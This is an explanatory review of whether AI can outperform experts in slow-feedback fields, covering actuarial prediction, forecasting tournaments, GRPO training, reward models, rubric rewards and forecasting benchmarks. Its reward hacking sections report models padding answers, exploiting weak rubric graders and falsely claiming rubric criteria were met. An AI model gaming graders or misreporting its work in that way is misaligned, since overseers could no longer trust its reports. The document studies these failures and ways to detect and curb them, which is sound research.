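If experts are inconsistent and weigh evidence poorly, even a crude formula should be able to beat them. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' informal judgment with statistical prediction. The statistical method did at least as well in every one. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

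Dawes also asked how good the formula has to be. He compared the judges with three formulas: a model of each judge, a sum that gives every cue equal weight, and the best possible weighted sum, which researchers could work out only after seeing the outcomes. The numbers are correlations with those outcomes.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Equal weights | Best weights, with hindsight |
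|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| First-year grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse under an invented formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The judges achieved between 35% and 87% of the hindsight figure, compared with 74% to 100% for equal weights. Even random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, as long as each cue counted in the right direction. Some of these numbers are not very reliable. The admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students, and weights chosen with hindsight always look better than they would on new cases. But the models of the judges beat the judges in all five studies.

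Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for models of the officers. Lewis Goldberg then adjusted some badly skewed financial ratios, rebuilt the models, and found that most of them beat the officers they were based on. Dawes adds that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, would have classified 80% of the firms correctly.

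Two of these methods don't need a record of outcomes. A model of a judge requires only the cues and the judge's opinions, and equal weighting requires only knowing whether each cue is a good or bad sign. Dawes gives the example of choosing graduate students for their eventual professional fulfilment, which nobody could measure until at least 20 years after they finished. A committee could still add up test scores, grades and references, and it would probably choose better than by intuition. So an AI system could improve on expert judgment in a field with almost no feedback by applying the experts' own knowledge more consistently than they do.

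The improvement would have limits. Nobody would know for 20 years how well the committee's formula had worked. The formula would also repeat any mistake the experts made about the direction of a cue. A doctor might make such a mistake by expecting a newborn with an infection to show the same signs as an adult. The gains in the table are also often small in absolute terms. A university dean complained to Dawes that a correlation of 0.4 was no real improvement on 0.2, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the dean was assuming both that the rest of a student's future was predictable and that somebody could predict it.

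### The Good Judgment Project

Meehl's and Dawes's comparisons provide little evidence about world politics, where Tetlock's specialists had done no better than newspaper readers. In 2011 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team, the Good Judgment Project, in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before the end of the year.

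The organisers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. On a yes-or-no question, it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report experiments from the first two years, covering 199 questions. They assigned people at random to work alone or in teams, and to receive training or not. The training in probability took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy in both years. For the second year,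 the researchers also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. These are the average scores for that year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
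| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week of a question, the superforecasters were about as accurate as untrained individuals were in the last week, when much of the answer was often visible. They also didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if their first-year success had been luck. The cause of their accuracy is harder to identify, because they weren't randomly assigned, had talented teammates, and worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question when members of ordinary teams made 1.6.

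The project gained further accuracy by combining forecasts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's victory over the simple average of the crowd partly to better algorithms for combining them. The best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and pushed the combined probability away from 50%. The last step makes sense when people have different evidence. If ten people each arrive at 70% for separate reasons, their combined evidence justifies more than 70%.

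These results weaken the claim that politics is simply unpredictable. Predictive cues existed, and a cheap course taught people to use them better. But the questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418, so the tournament provides no evidence about forecasts thirty years ahead. It also doesn't show that people can become skilled without feedback, because the organisers made part of a hard-to-check field checkable by writing questions precise enough to score.

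### Many copies and long archives

People also have limits that come from the length of a career. Suppose a strategist is right on 55% of yes-or-no decisions. That edge over a coin-flipper would be worth a fortune to a large company. But by the same statistical standards that required 194 known results to detect a 60% success rate, showing that this smaller edge is real takes about 780:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

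At ten decisions a year, a human expert would need 78 years to see 780 results. A thousand copies of an AI system making ten decisions each would produce 10,000 results in a year, and would pass 780 within a month if the results came in at once. If each result took five years to appear, the developer would also have to wait five years, but all the results would then arrive together.

A profession with a thousand members also produces 10,000 results a year, and insurers and hospitals have long pooled their records. But no doctor can read and remember 10,000 case files, and a statistician's findings may take years to change what other people do. A developer, by contrast, can train one model on every file and then copy it.

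A machine doesn't have to wait for outcomes that somebody has already recorded. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast, published in 2023, on global records from 1979 to 2017 in six-hour steps, or about 57,000 snapshots of the atmosphere. Training took about four weeks, whereas a human forecaster would need the same 39 years to watch about 1,400 consecutive ten-day periods. GraphCast's ten-day forecasts beat those of the leading conventional system on 90% of the measures in its developers' comparison.

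Few fields have records as good as those for weather. The laws of physics were the same in 2017 as in 1979, and instruments recorded what happened whether or not anyone had forecast it. Forecasts don't change the weather, so the records don't contain the distortion that misled Hogarth's hiring manager. GraphCast also benefited from earlier science, because its training data came from a physics-based model that filled the gaps between measurements. A company's files on its acquisitions have none of these advantages.

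### What pooling can't fix

The pooling calculation assumes that the results are independent. If a recession ruins most of the year's investments, a thousand copies will all see bad results at once, and this reveals little about whether their decisions were good. The usual adjustment, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between any two results, gives the number of independent results that $n$ pooled results are worth:

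$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of only 0.01, the 10,000 results give about as much information as 99 independent ones. Adding more copies barely helps, because that number can never rise above 100. A developer can partly avoid this problem by having half the copies follow one strategy and half another in the same year, since the recession would hit both groups. Distinguishing 55% from 50% would then take about 3,100 results in total, which a thousand copies could produce in a year, provided that the recession affected both strategies equally.

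Copies of one model also share its mistakes. Mellers and colleagues note that the errors of independent forecasters should balance out when their forecasts are combined. People trained in different places weight the cues differently, so averaging their judgments can improve both consistency and matching. Averaging a thousand answers from the same model mostly improves consistency. In the earlier example, this would raise achievement from 0.28 to 0.40, and averaging more answers would not raise it further.

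Archives are less useful where the world changes. Records of retail expansion from the 1980s predate online shopping, so a model could learn the patterns in them perfectly and still give bad advice. A thousand copies of the model working today can collect a large sample before conditions change much, but only if the results come quickly. When the results of a decision take ten years to appear, the most recent ones available are from decisions made ten years ago.

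Other outcomes are never recorded. A thousand copies of an AI system that all reject the same kind of job applicant learn no more about those applicants than Hogarth's hiring manager did. The copies could accept a few at random, and one unlucky hire would be less likely to discourage a developer who had thousands of others to look at. But it would not be acceptable to randomly withhold a standard treatment from patients who are likely to need it.

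Some events have no useful precedent. One question in the tournament's first year was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A larger archive would have given a better estimate of how often such events happen, but it could not have made the stabbing predictable.

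### Sotala's case for room above the human level

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) uses research on expertise to argue that AI could far surpass human experts, perhaps even in fields that now seem unpredictable. Sotala was answering writers who thought the world's complexity limits how much intelligence is useful. Their point has some merit, because small errors can grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by only two days, and extending it by eight days requires measurements 16 times as accurate.

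Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason why people should be close to them. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal, run on little energy and send signals through slow neurons, so it would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at the level these constraints allow. Sotala also cites Klein's estimate that people can imagine only about three causes interacting over about six steps, whereas computer models handle thousands of variables. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead better than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead, probably without considering vastly more factors. A forecaster who could keep moderately more in mind might therefore forecast much better.

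The evidence on judges and formulas supports the first part of this. People fall short of what the available cues allow, sometimes by more than half, and for reasons, such as inconsistency, that a machine can largely avoid. But the room for improvement varies a great deal. The people who estimated the value of ellipses had little left to gain, and for neurosis and psychosis even the best weights reached only 0.46. The argument from coincidence doesn't show how much room a particular field has, or whether corporate strategy is more like the ellipses or the Hodgkin's biopsies.

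Sotala also overstates how fast people improved in the forecasting tournament. He writes that the superforecasters' Brier score improved from 0.25 at the end of the first year to 0.07 at the end of the second. The 0.07 is their average for forecasts made in the last week of a question, when forecasting is easiest. In the first week of the second year's questions, they scored 0.25. They were still far ahead of everyone else, but Mellers and colleagues say that no one knows how close they were to the best possible score.

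On feedback, Sotala points out that chess players improve mainly by studying published games, guessing the grandmaster's next move and then looking it up. An AI could learn similarly from videos, forums and scientific papers, testing its predictions of human behaviour against what people did. This seems right for anything the record contains. An archive of negotiations shows how people reacted to an offer, so a model could become very good at predicting reactions. But the archive usually won't show whether a different offer would have produced a better deal, and the negotiators' choices are much weaker evidence of how to negotiate well than a grandmaster's moves are of how to play chess well.

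A story that Sotala takes from Klein has a similar problem. A professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, and did fairly well. He overestimated how fast unemployment would rise because he hadn't foreseen the government's reluctance to close unproductive factories. Sotala suggests adding the government's caution to the next model. But the professor learned about this variable by watching the transition, which Poland would not repeat. Other countries' transitions could provide a few more cases, though their governments and factories differed.

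Sotala's best example is weather forecasting, which used to rely on guesswork and became a field with valid cues. The example shows that a field can become more predictable as knowledge and technology improve, so human failure today doesn't prove that a machine couldn't succeed later. It gives much less support to Sotala's further conclusion that AI might go from modest ability to dominance within days or weeks. Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather from the laws of physics in 1904, but the first computer forecast came in 1950, and global coverage came only with satellites. Better reasoning could have shortened some of that time, but people would still have had to build and launch the satellites.

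## How can an AI be trained where success cannot be checked quickly?

To learn from its own attempts, a model needs a score for each one. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the score. Elsewhere, developers get it from a model of human preferences, a list of criteria, a simulated workplace or the known outcome of a past event. They can also divide the work into parts and score each part. The rest of the training stays much the same.

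### RLVR on one problem

Take the problem of adding up all the whole numbers up to 200 that are divisible by 3 but not by 5. The answer is 5,268. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, describe training models at the Chinese technology company Tencent. With their settings, this problem would go through four steps:

1. The model attempts the problem 16 times. It picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. Say that four reach 5,268, while most of the others forget to remove the multiples of 15 and get 6,633.
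2. A checker compares each final answer with the stored one and gives 1 for a match and −1 otherwise.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score, which is −0.5 here. A right attempt ends up with 1.5 and a wrong one with −0.5.
4. The program adjusts the model so that the words in the right attempts become slightly more likely and the words in the wrong attempts slightly less likely, in proportion to those numbers.

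Researchers call this method group relative policy optimization (GRPO) because it compares each attempt with the others in its group. A cap on each update stops one lucky batch from changing the model too much. After hundreds of updates on many thousands of problems, the model more often does things that tend to produce right answers, such as checking for double counting, without anyone having to show it a good solution.

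If all 16 attempts get the same score, step 3 turns every score into zero and the model learns nothing. Zeng and colleagues therefore had another model try each of their science questions eight times and dropped those it always or never got right, which removed almost half of more than 230,000 questions. The check covers only the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

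Only step 2 requires a checkable task. The other steps work with any score, however bad.

### Reward models

A reward model learns to score answers from people's choices between them. In the usual method, people see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developer then trains the reward model to give scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ that fit those choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

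A one-point lead for answer A means people would prefer it about 73% of the time. This method needs thousands of comparisons from people who can recognise the better answer.

Zeng and colleagues used a reward model to score answers to 36,125 everyday prompts, including writing tasks and casual conversation, on a scale from −5 to 5. When they trained only on such prompts, their models rarely learned to reason step by step, and the answers got longer. Reward models tend to favour long answers, so the models could raise their scores by writing more. The researchers therefore penalised answers that were more than 512 tokens (word fragments) longer than the reasoning before them. They also mixed in mathematics and science problems with known answers. The resulting models did well on tests of open-ended tasks, but somebody had to notice the problem with length before the penalty could be added.

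This is a mild case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which training against a reward model helped up to a point, after which the answers' scores from a better reward model kept falling.

Like the models of judges that Dawes tested, a reward model copies the mistakes its judges share. If directors prefer confident expansion plans, a model trained on their choices will reward confidence, even if confident plans do no better.

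### Why the best score can belong to a mediocre answer

Even an unbiased grader causes problems when a developer selects strongly on its scores. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the attempt's true value plus an error. The true values and errors are normally distributed around zero, and the true values have a standard deviation of 1.

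The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the error also has a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$, so the winning score averages about 3.5. How much of that is real depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from true value $V$ rather than error $E$:

$$\text{expected true value} = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2} \times \text{score}$$

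Here the fraction is a half, so the winner is truly worth about 1.8.

| Grader's error | Average score of the winner | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation 1, plus a 1% chance of 10 extra points | 7.9 | 0.8 |

Larger grading errors make the winning attempt look better. But more attempts still help as long as the errors are normally distributed and independent of each other and of true value. With an error standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 10,000 attempts would have a true value of about 2.7.

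In the last row, the error has a heavier tail, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Each attempt has a 1% chance of mistakenly getting 10 extra points from the grader. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 100 attempts is 63%, and such an attempt almost always wins, whatever its quality. With only 10 attempts, the winner's true value would be about 1.0, so the other 90 make the result worse. If the probability of an error falls slowly enough as its size grows, for example as a power of the size, adding attempts eventually brings the winner's true value back to that of an average attempt.

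Training on a grader's scores is riskier than using them once to pick a winner. Step 4 makes whatever scored well more likely next time, so a trick that fools the grader in 1% of attempts can spread to most attempts. The errors are then no longer independent, because the model has learned to produce them.

### Rubrics and a measured case of reward hacking

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, two for asking about breathlessness and one for a calm tone. An AI grader checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the share of points earned. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats RLVR as the special case of a rubric whose only criterion is whether the answer is correct. The method needs an expert who can say in advance what a good answer contains, and a grader that can recognise it.

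Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this works at the data company Scale AI. They trained a small open model on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric, and repeated the experiment with science prompts. They ran each experiment with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models that took no part in the training graded the same answers.

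Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the model's newly earned credits on the grading criteria the whole panel rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's apparent progress was false. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The graders made ordinary mistakes, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, or accepting a remark on the right topic in place of the right claim.

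The stronger grader solved only part of the problem. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. Training raised the answers' completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

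Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for containing something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. An expert can list what an answer about chest pain should mention, but not every false or distracting thing it might add. The judges without rubrics were also AI models, so this experiment doesn't show what doctors would have preferred. On individual criteria, though, the panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

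Adding up points also lets an answer miss a critical criterion and make up the points on easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. In the chest pain example, an answer could leave out calling an ambulance and still score fairly well. Requiring an answer to meet certain criteria together prevents this.

Models can also fool a grader by claiming to have done work they haven't done. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric when the required derivation was missing. By step 600, all eight attempts received full marks on 41% of the prompts. The model could learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts, just as a model learns nothing from a mathematics problem when every attempt gets the same score.

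### Simulated workplaces

Much professional work requires a series of actions rather than one answer, so developers build simulated workplaces where a model can act and see what happens. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a customer support organisation with over 2,500 records and 23 software tools. Experts wrote rubrics for the tasks. After one pass through the training tasks, a model's success rate on new tasks in the same simulated company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The model also improved on some outside tests.

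The feedback is fast, but it is only about the simulation. A program can check within seconds whether the model issued the correct refund, but a simulated result for whether the customer will still be shopping there in two years depends on what the designers assumed about customer behavior. Hogarth and Soyer's simulations could use known probabilities, but someone simulating a supermarket's entry into a new country would have to guess how competitors would respond.

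Simulations can also oversimplify office work. *WorkWorlds* (2026) argues that when experts build an environment around one task, they leave out important parts of the job, and the result depends on their personal experience. A real employee joins a company whose databases and history existed long before the task. The researchers therefore reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's records before adding any tasks. Two experts, each with over ten years in the industry, then wrote eight tasks based on real events at the firm. Each expert also built a separate environment for every task, so the researchers could measure how much the choice of environment or expert changes an AI agent's score.

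### Who makes the tasks, and what they cost

AI companies buy much of this material. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. One of the largest is Mercor, which began as a recruitment platform. The Chinese-language *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes a project in which several hundred workers invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and then listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

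Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds to its expert contractors. In July it bought Deeptune, which makes simulated environments, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend an estimated $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, though that spending covers far more than simulated environments.

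黄小艺 and 王兆洋 (2026), in *AI 数据公司凶猛*, report Chinese asking prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of a user's behaviour. A complete recording of someone doing a work task can cost around 10,000 yuan. Buyers now test how much each purchase improves a model, and blacklist suppliers of bad data. Quality is a problem even in programming, where checking should be easiest. OpenAI stopped using the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and an examination of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

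Public tests of AI agents still cover occupations unevenly. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 of these tests with the US government's list of occupations. Only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five test questions. The tests reach 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 21 of 56 in management and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor has an interest in showing that more tests are needed, and the count leaves out any tests developers have bought privately. But one would expect this pattern if people write tests first where answers are easy to check.

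AI now does a good part of the work of building training tasks and the checks for them. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a Tencent system that generates office tasks, sets up the applications and files, runs AI agents on the tasks and writes programs that check the results. The system also tracks which skills the existing tasks don't cover. *AgentMercury* (2026) used AI agents to create business environments, and training in those environments raised a small model's average score on company workflows from 12.3 to 15.7. AI also wrote the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used.

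This should make imitation workplaces much cheaper to build, and automated AI researchers would presumably lower the cost further. But an AI can write a reliable checker only if it already knows, or can look up, what counts as success. It can build a thousand imitation expense reports that way, but it can't find out which acquisitions will turn out well just by writing a rubric.

### Past events as delayed answers

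Real outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of what a good answer looks like, but they arrive late. *OpenForecaster* explains how to avoid the wait. A model has no information about events after the date of its latest training data, so its developers can ask it to forecast events that have already happened since then and score the forecasts immediately.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took a model released in July 2025 and trained it on 1,028 events from the following months on Polymarket, a website where people bet on news events. The model searched news articles published up to the forecast date, then gave a probability for each possible outcome. The researchers asked about most events on several dates, which produced 3,965 training forecasts. On events from March to May 2026, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better), while equal probabilities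 for every option would have scored 0.771. The outcome it rated most likely came true on 50.5% of questions, up from 41.6% before training. The trained model was still less accurate than the betting crowd.

Training on several dates per event clearly helped. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, perhaps because these depend less on finding one decisive news story.

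Even with true outcomes, a detail of the training method can teach the wrong lesson. After step 3, the standard form of GRPO also divides each number by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose that an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts are all close to 80%. Small differences between these forecasts change the Brier score about four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing by the spread therefore gives the less likely outcome only a quarter of its proper weight, and the model learns to aim for

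$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2/4} \approx 94\%$$

Ye and colleagues proved a general version of this result and confirmed the problem in training. Models trained with the division became overconfident, although they picked the right outcome about as often. Omitting the division fixed the overconfidence. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns more generally that models trained on outcomes can drift towards forecasts of 0% or 100%.

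Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports training a model on about 10,000 past forecasting questions. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. Without prepared research and forecasting tools, the gain was only 3 points.

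Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller model on 2,113 Polymarket questions that the crowd considered uncertain. It scored 0.254, just ahead of 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. Their version of the Brier score is half the one above, so always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model. The crowd, whose prices the researchers hid from the models, scored about 0.19.

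Part of the difficulty may have come from preventing cheating. A search engine can return a page that reveals what happened, and training would then reward the model for finding the answer rather than forecasting it. To prevent this, Afifi and colleagues filtered every search result by website and date, then had another AI model check it. In one example, the filter blocked two pages about US-Iran relations that the model tried to read.

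A bigger limit is how far ahead the model can practise forecasting. The questions in Afifi and colleagues' study closed 7 to 90 days after the forecast, and this method can't easily go much further, because the events have to be more recent than the model's training data. To practise ten-year forecasts, developers would need to train a model only on text that is at least ten years old, at considerable expense. In *FutureWorld* (2026), the model instead forecasts events that haven't happened yet and developers update it when the outcomes arrive, so training is as slow as the events.

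Forecasting is also easier to score than deciding. A model can learn from records to predict which supermarkets' foreign branches will close, but scoring a board's decision to expand abroad would also require knowing what would have happened if the company had not expanded.

### Scoring a long task in parts

Waiting for the outcome also provides little information about which parts of a model's work were good. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by AI agents to forecast 30 live events. Attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes are too noisy to reveal bad reasoning. But with only 30 events, the errors might also have mattered less than the researchers thought.

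Their solution was to divide each attempt into segments. When the agent finishes a line of research, it writes a summary of its evidence, current probabilities and remaining questions, then starts the next segment from that summary. An AI grader scores each segment on the quality of its searching, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and record-keeping, and gives −1 for serious faults such as invented facts. Grading doesn't use the actual outcome, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

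This training improved the model's Brier score from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 later Polymarket questions (always answering 50% scores 0.25). GPT-5.5, a much more powerful general model, scored 0.205 without the summaries. Market prices scored 0.134, better than any of the models. So training on an AI grader's opinion of the reasoning improved real forecasts, at least over short periods.

It is less clear that the division into parts was responsible. Chai and colleagues also trained models with one score for the whole attempt. This made the forecasts worse with one training algorithm, but with GRPO it produced almost the same accuracy as scoring the segments. The models compared also had different starting points.

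The method assumes that good parts add up to a good whole, which is often false. On a test of 100 long office tasks, the *UI-Mate* system achieved 76.9% of the intermediate goals on average but completed only 41% of the tasks. A reviewer might approve every part of an expansion plan, from the market research to the choice of sites, even though the plan rests on a bad idea. Chai and colleagues could test their grader against outcomes that arrived within weeks, but the outcome of a ten-year strategy would arrive too late to help fix the grader.

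### Better graders and the cost of checking

Better graders have reduced reward hacking but not eliminated it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the stronger grader cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in both medicine and science. They also tested the models on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by doctors. There, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gains, while the model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end of training.

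Other repairs make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric changes from step to step. *RubricArmor* looks for faults in the rubric and fixes them before training starts. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining automatic checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

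Developers can also stop training before the damage gets serious. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the same point as the panel's scores, while the weak grader's scores kept climbing. The measurement requires no outside judge, but the researchers could trust it only because they had compared it with the panel's scores.

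All of these methods rely at some point on a judge who is better than the grader. *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), an article from the University of Cambridge, says that self-improving AI systems usually improve for a while and then level off, at a point that depends partly on how well they measure improvement. In mathematics, a program that needs little computing power can judge work that almost nobody could have produced. In many professions, though, judging a piece of work properly takes about as long as doing it. To check whether a recommendation to buy a company is sound, for example, a reviewer has to go back to the accounts, rebuild the valuation and question the assumptions about customers.

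Having experts check every attempt quickly becomes unaffordable at the scale of reinforcement learning. If a reviewer charges $100 an hour and needs three hours for each attempt, scoring 16 attempts at one problem costs $4,800, and a single pass through 10,000 problems costs $48 million. Developers therefore pay an expert to write a rubric once and have an AI apply it to every attempt, despite the risk of reward hacking. For the company purchase, even the three-hour review would produce only a better-informed opinion, because the outcome would not be known for years.

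## Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

If training a model on problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics, also made it better at other work, such as management, developers could improve its management skills without scoring management plans. Researchers have tested this, mostly on small open models, by training on one kind of task and testing on others. The results range from large gains to clear losses.

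### Mathematics practice and chat scores

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the prompts a model practised on and the way its answers were scored, which earlier comparisons had usually changed together. The experiments started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Every training run used 5,000 prompts and nearly identical settings. Each run's prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests, such as one for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong. The score came either from a check of the final answer or from a reward model that was not given the correct answer.

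The table gives results on four of the nine tests. MATH500 contains mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use open-ended requests. An AI judge compares the model's answer to each request with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the model won.

| Training prompts | Source of the score | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
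|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half web, half chat | Check for web, reward model for chat | 77.6 | 81.1 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
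| Half mathematics, half chat | Check for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone raised the Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2. This was about 70% of the gain from chat training, compared with 45% on AlpacaEval 2. Yin and colleagues conclude that skills transfer more from chat to mathematics than from mathematics to chat. Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Training with answer checks improved chat only up to a point. Another model of the same size, trained this way on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

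Much of the jump from 26.5 may have had little to do with reasoning. The untrained model kept writing until it reached the length limit on a quarter of the Arena-Hard requests, compared with 3% after mathematics training. A model that learns to answer the question and stop will win many more comparisons, even if its judgment is no better.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Yin and colleagues repeated the training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. Mathematics training raised its Arena-Hard score only from 26.0 to 27.2, while chat training raised it to 45.9. The mathematics training also added only three points on MATH500, so the model had less new skill to carry over. Still, if practice in mathematics improved the model's judgment about open-ended requests, we would expect a larger gain on Arena-Hard.

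Zeng and colleagues found that their models rarely learned to reason step by step from chat prompts alone, so they made mathematics and science almost 90% of their training prompts. This seems to contradict the finding that chat practice helps with mathematics. But Zeng and colleagues wanted models that reason at length before answering, whereas Yin and colleagues studied fairly short answers without a separate reasoning stage. Chat practice could improve short answers without producing long reasoning.

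### When practice doesn't carry over

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found little transfer from mathematics and programming to law, medicine and finance. It compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points on the kinds of task each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points on other kinds.
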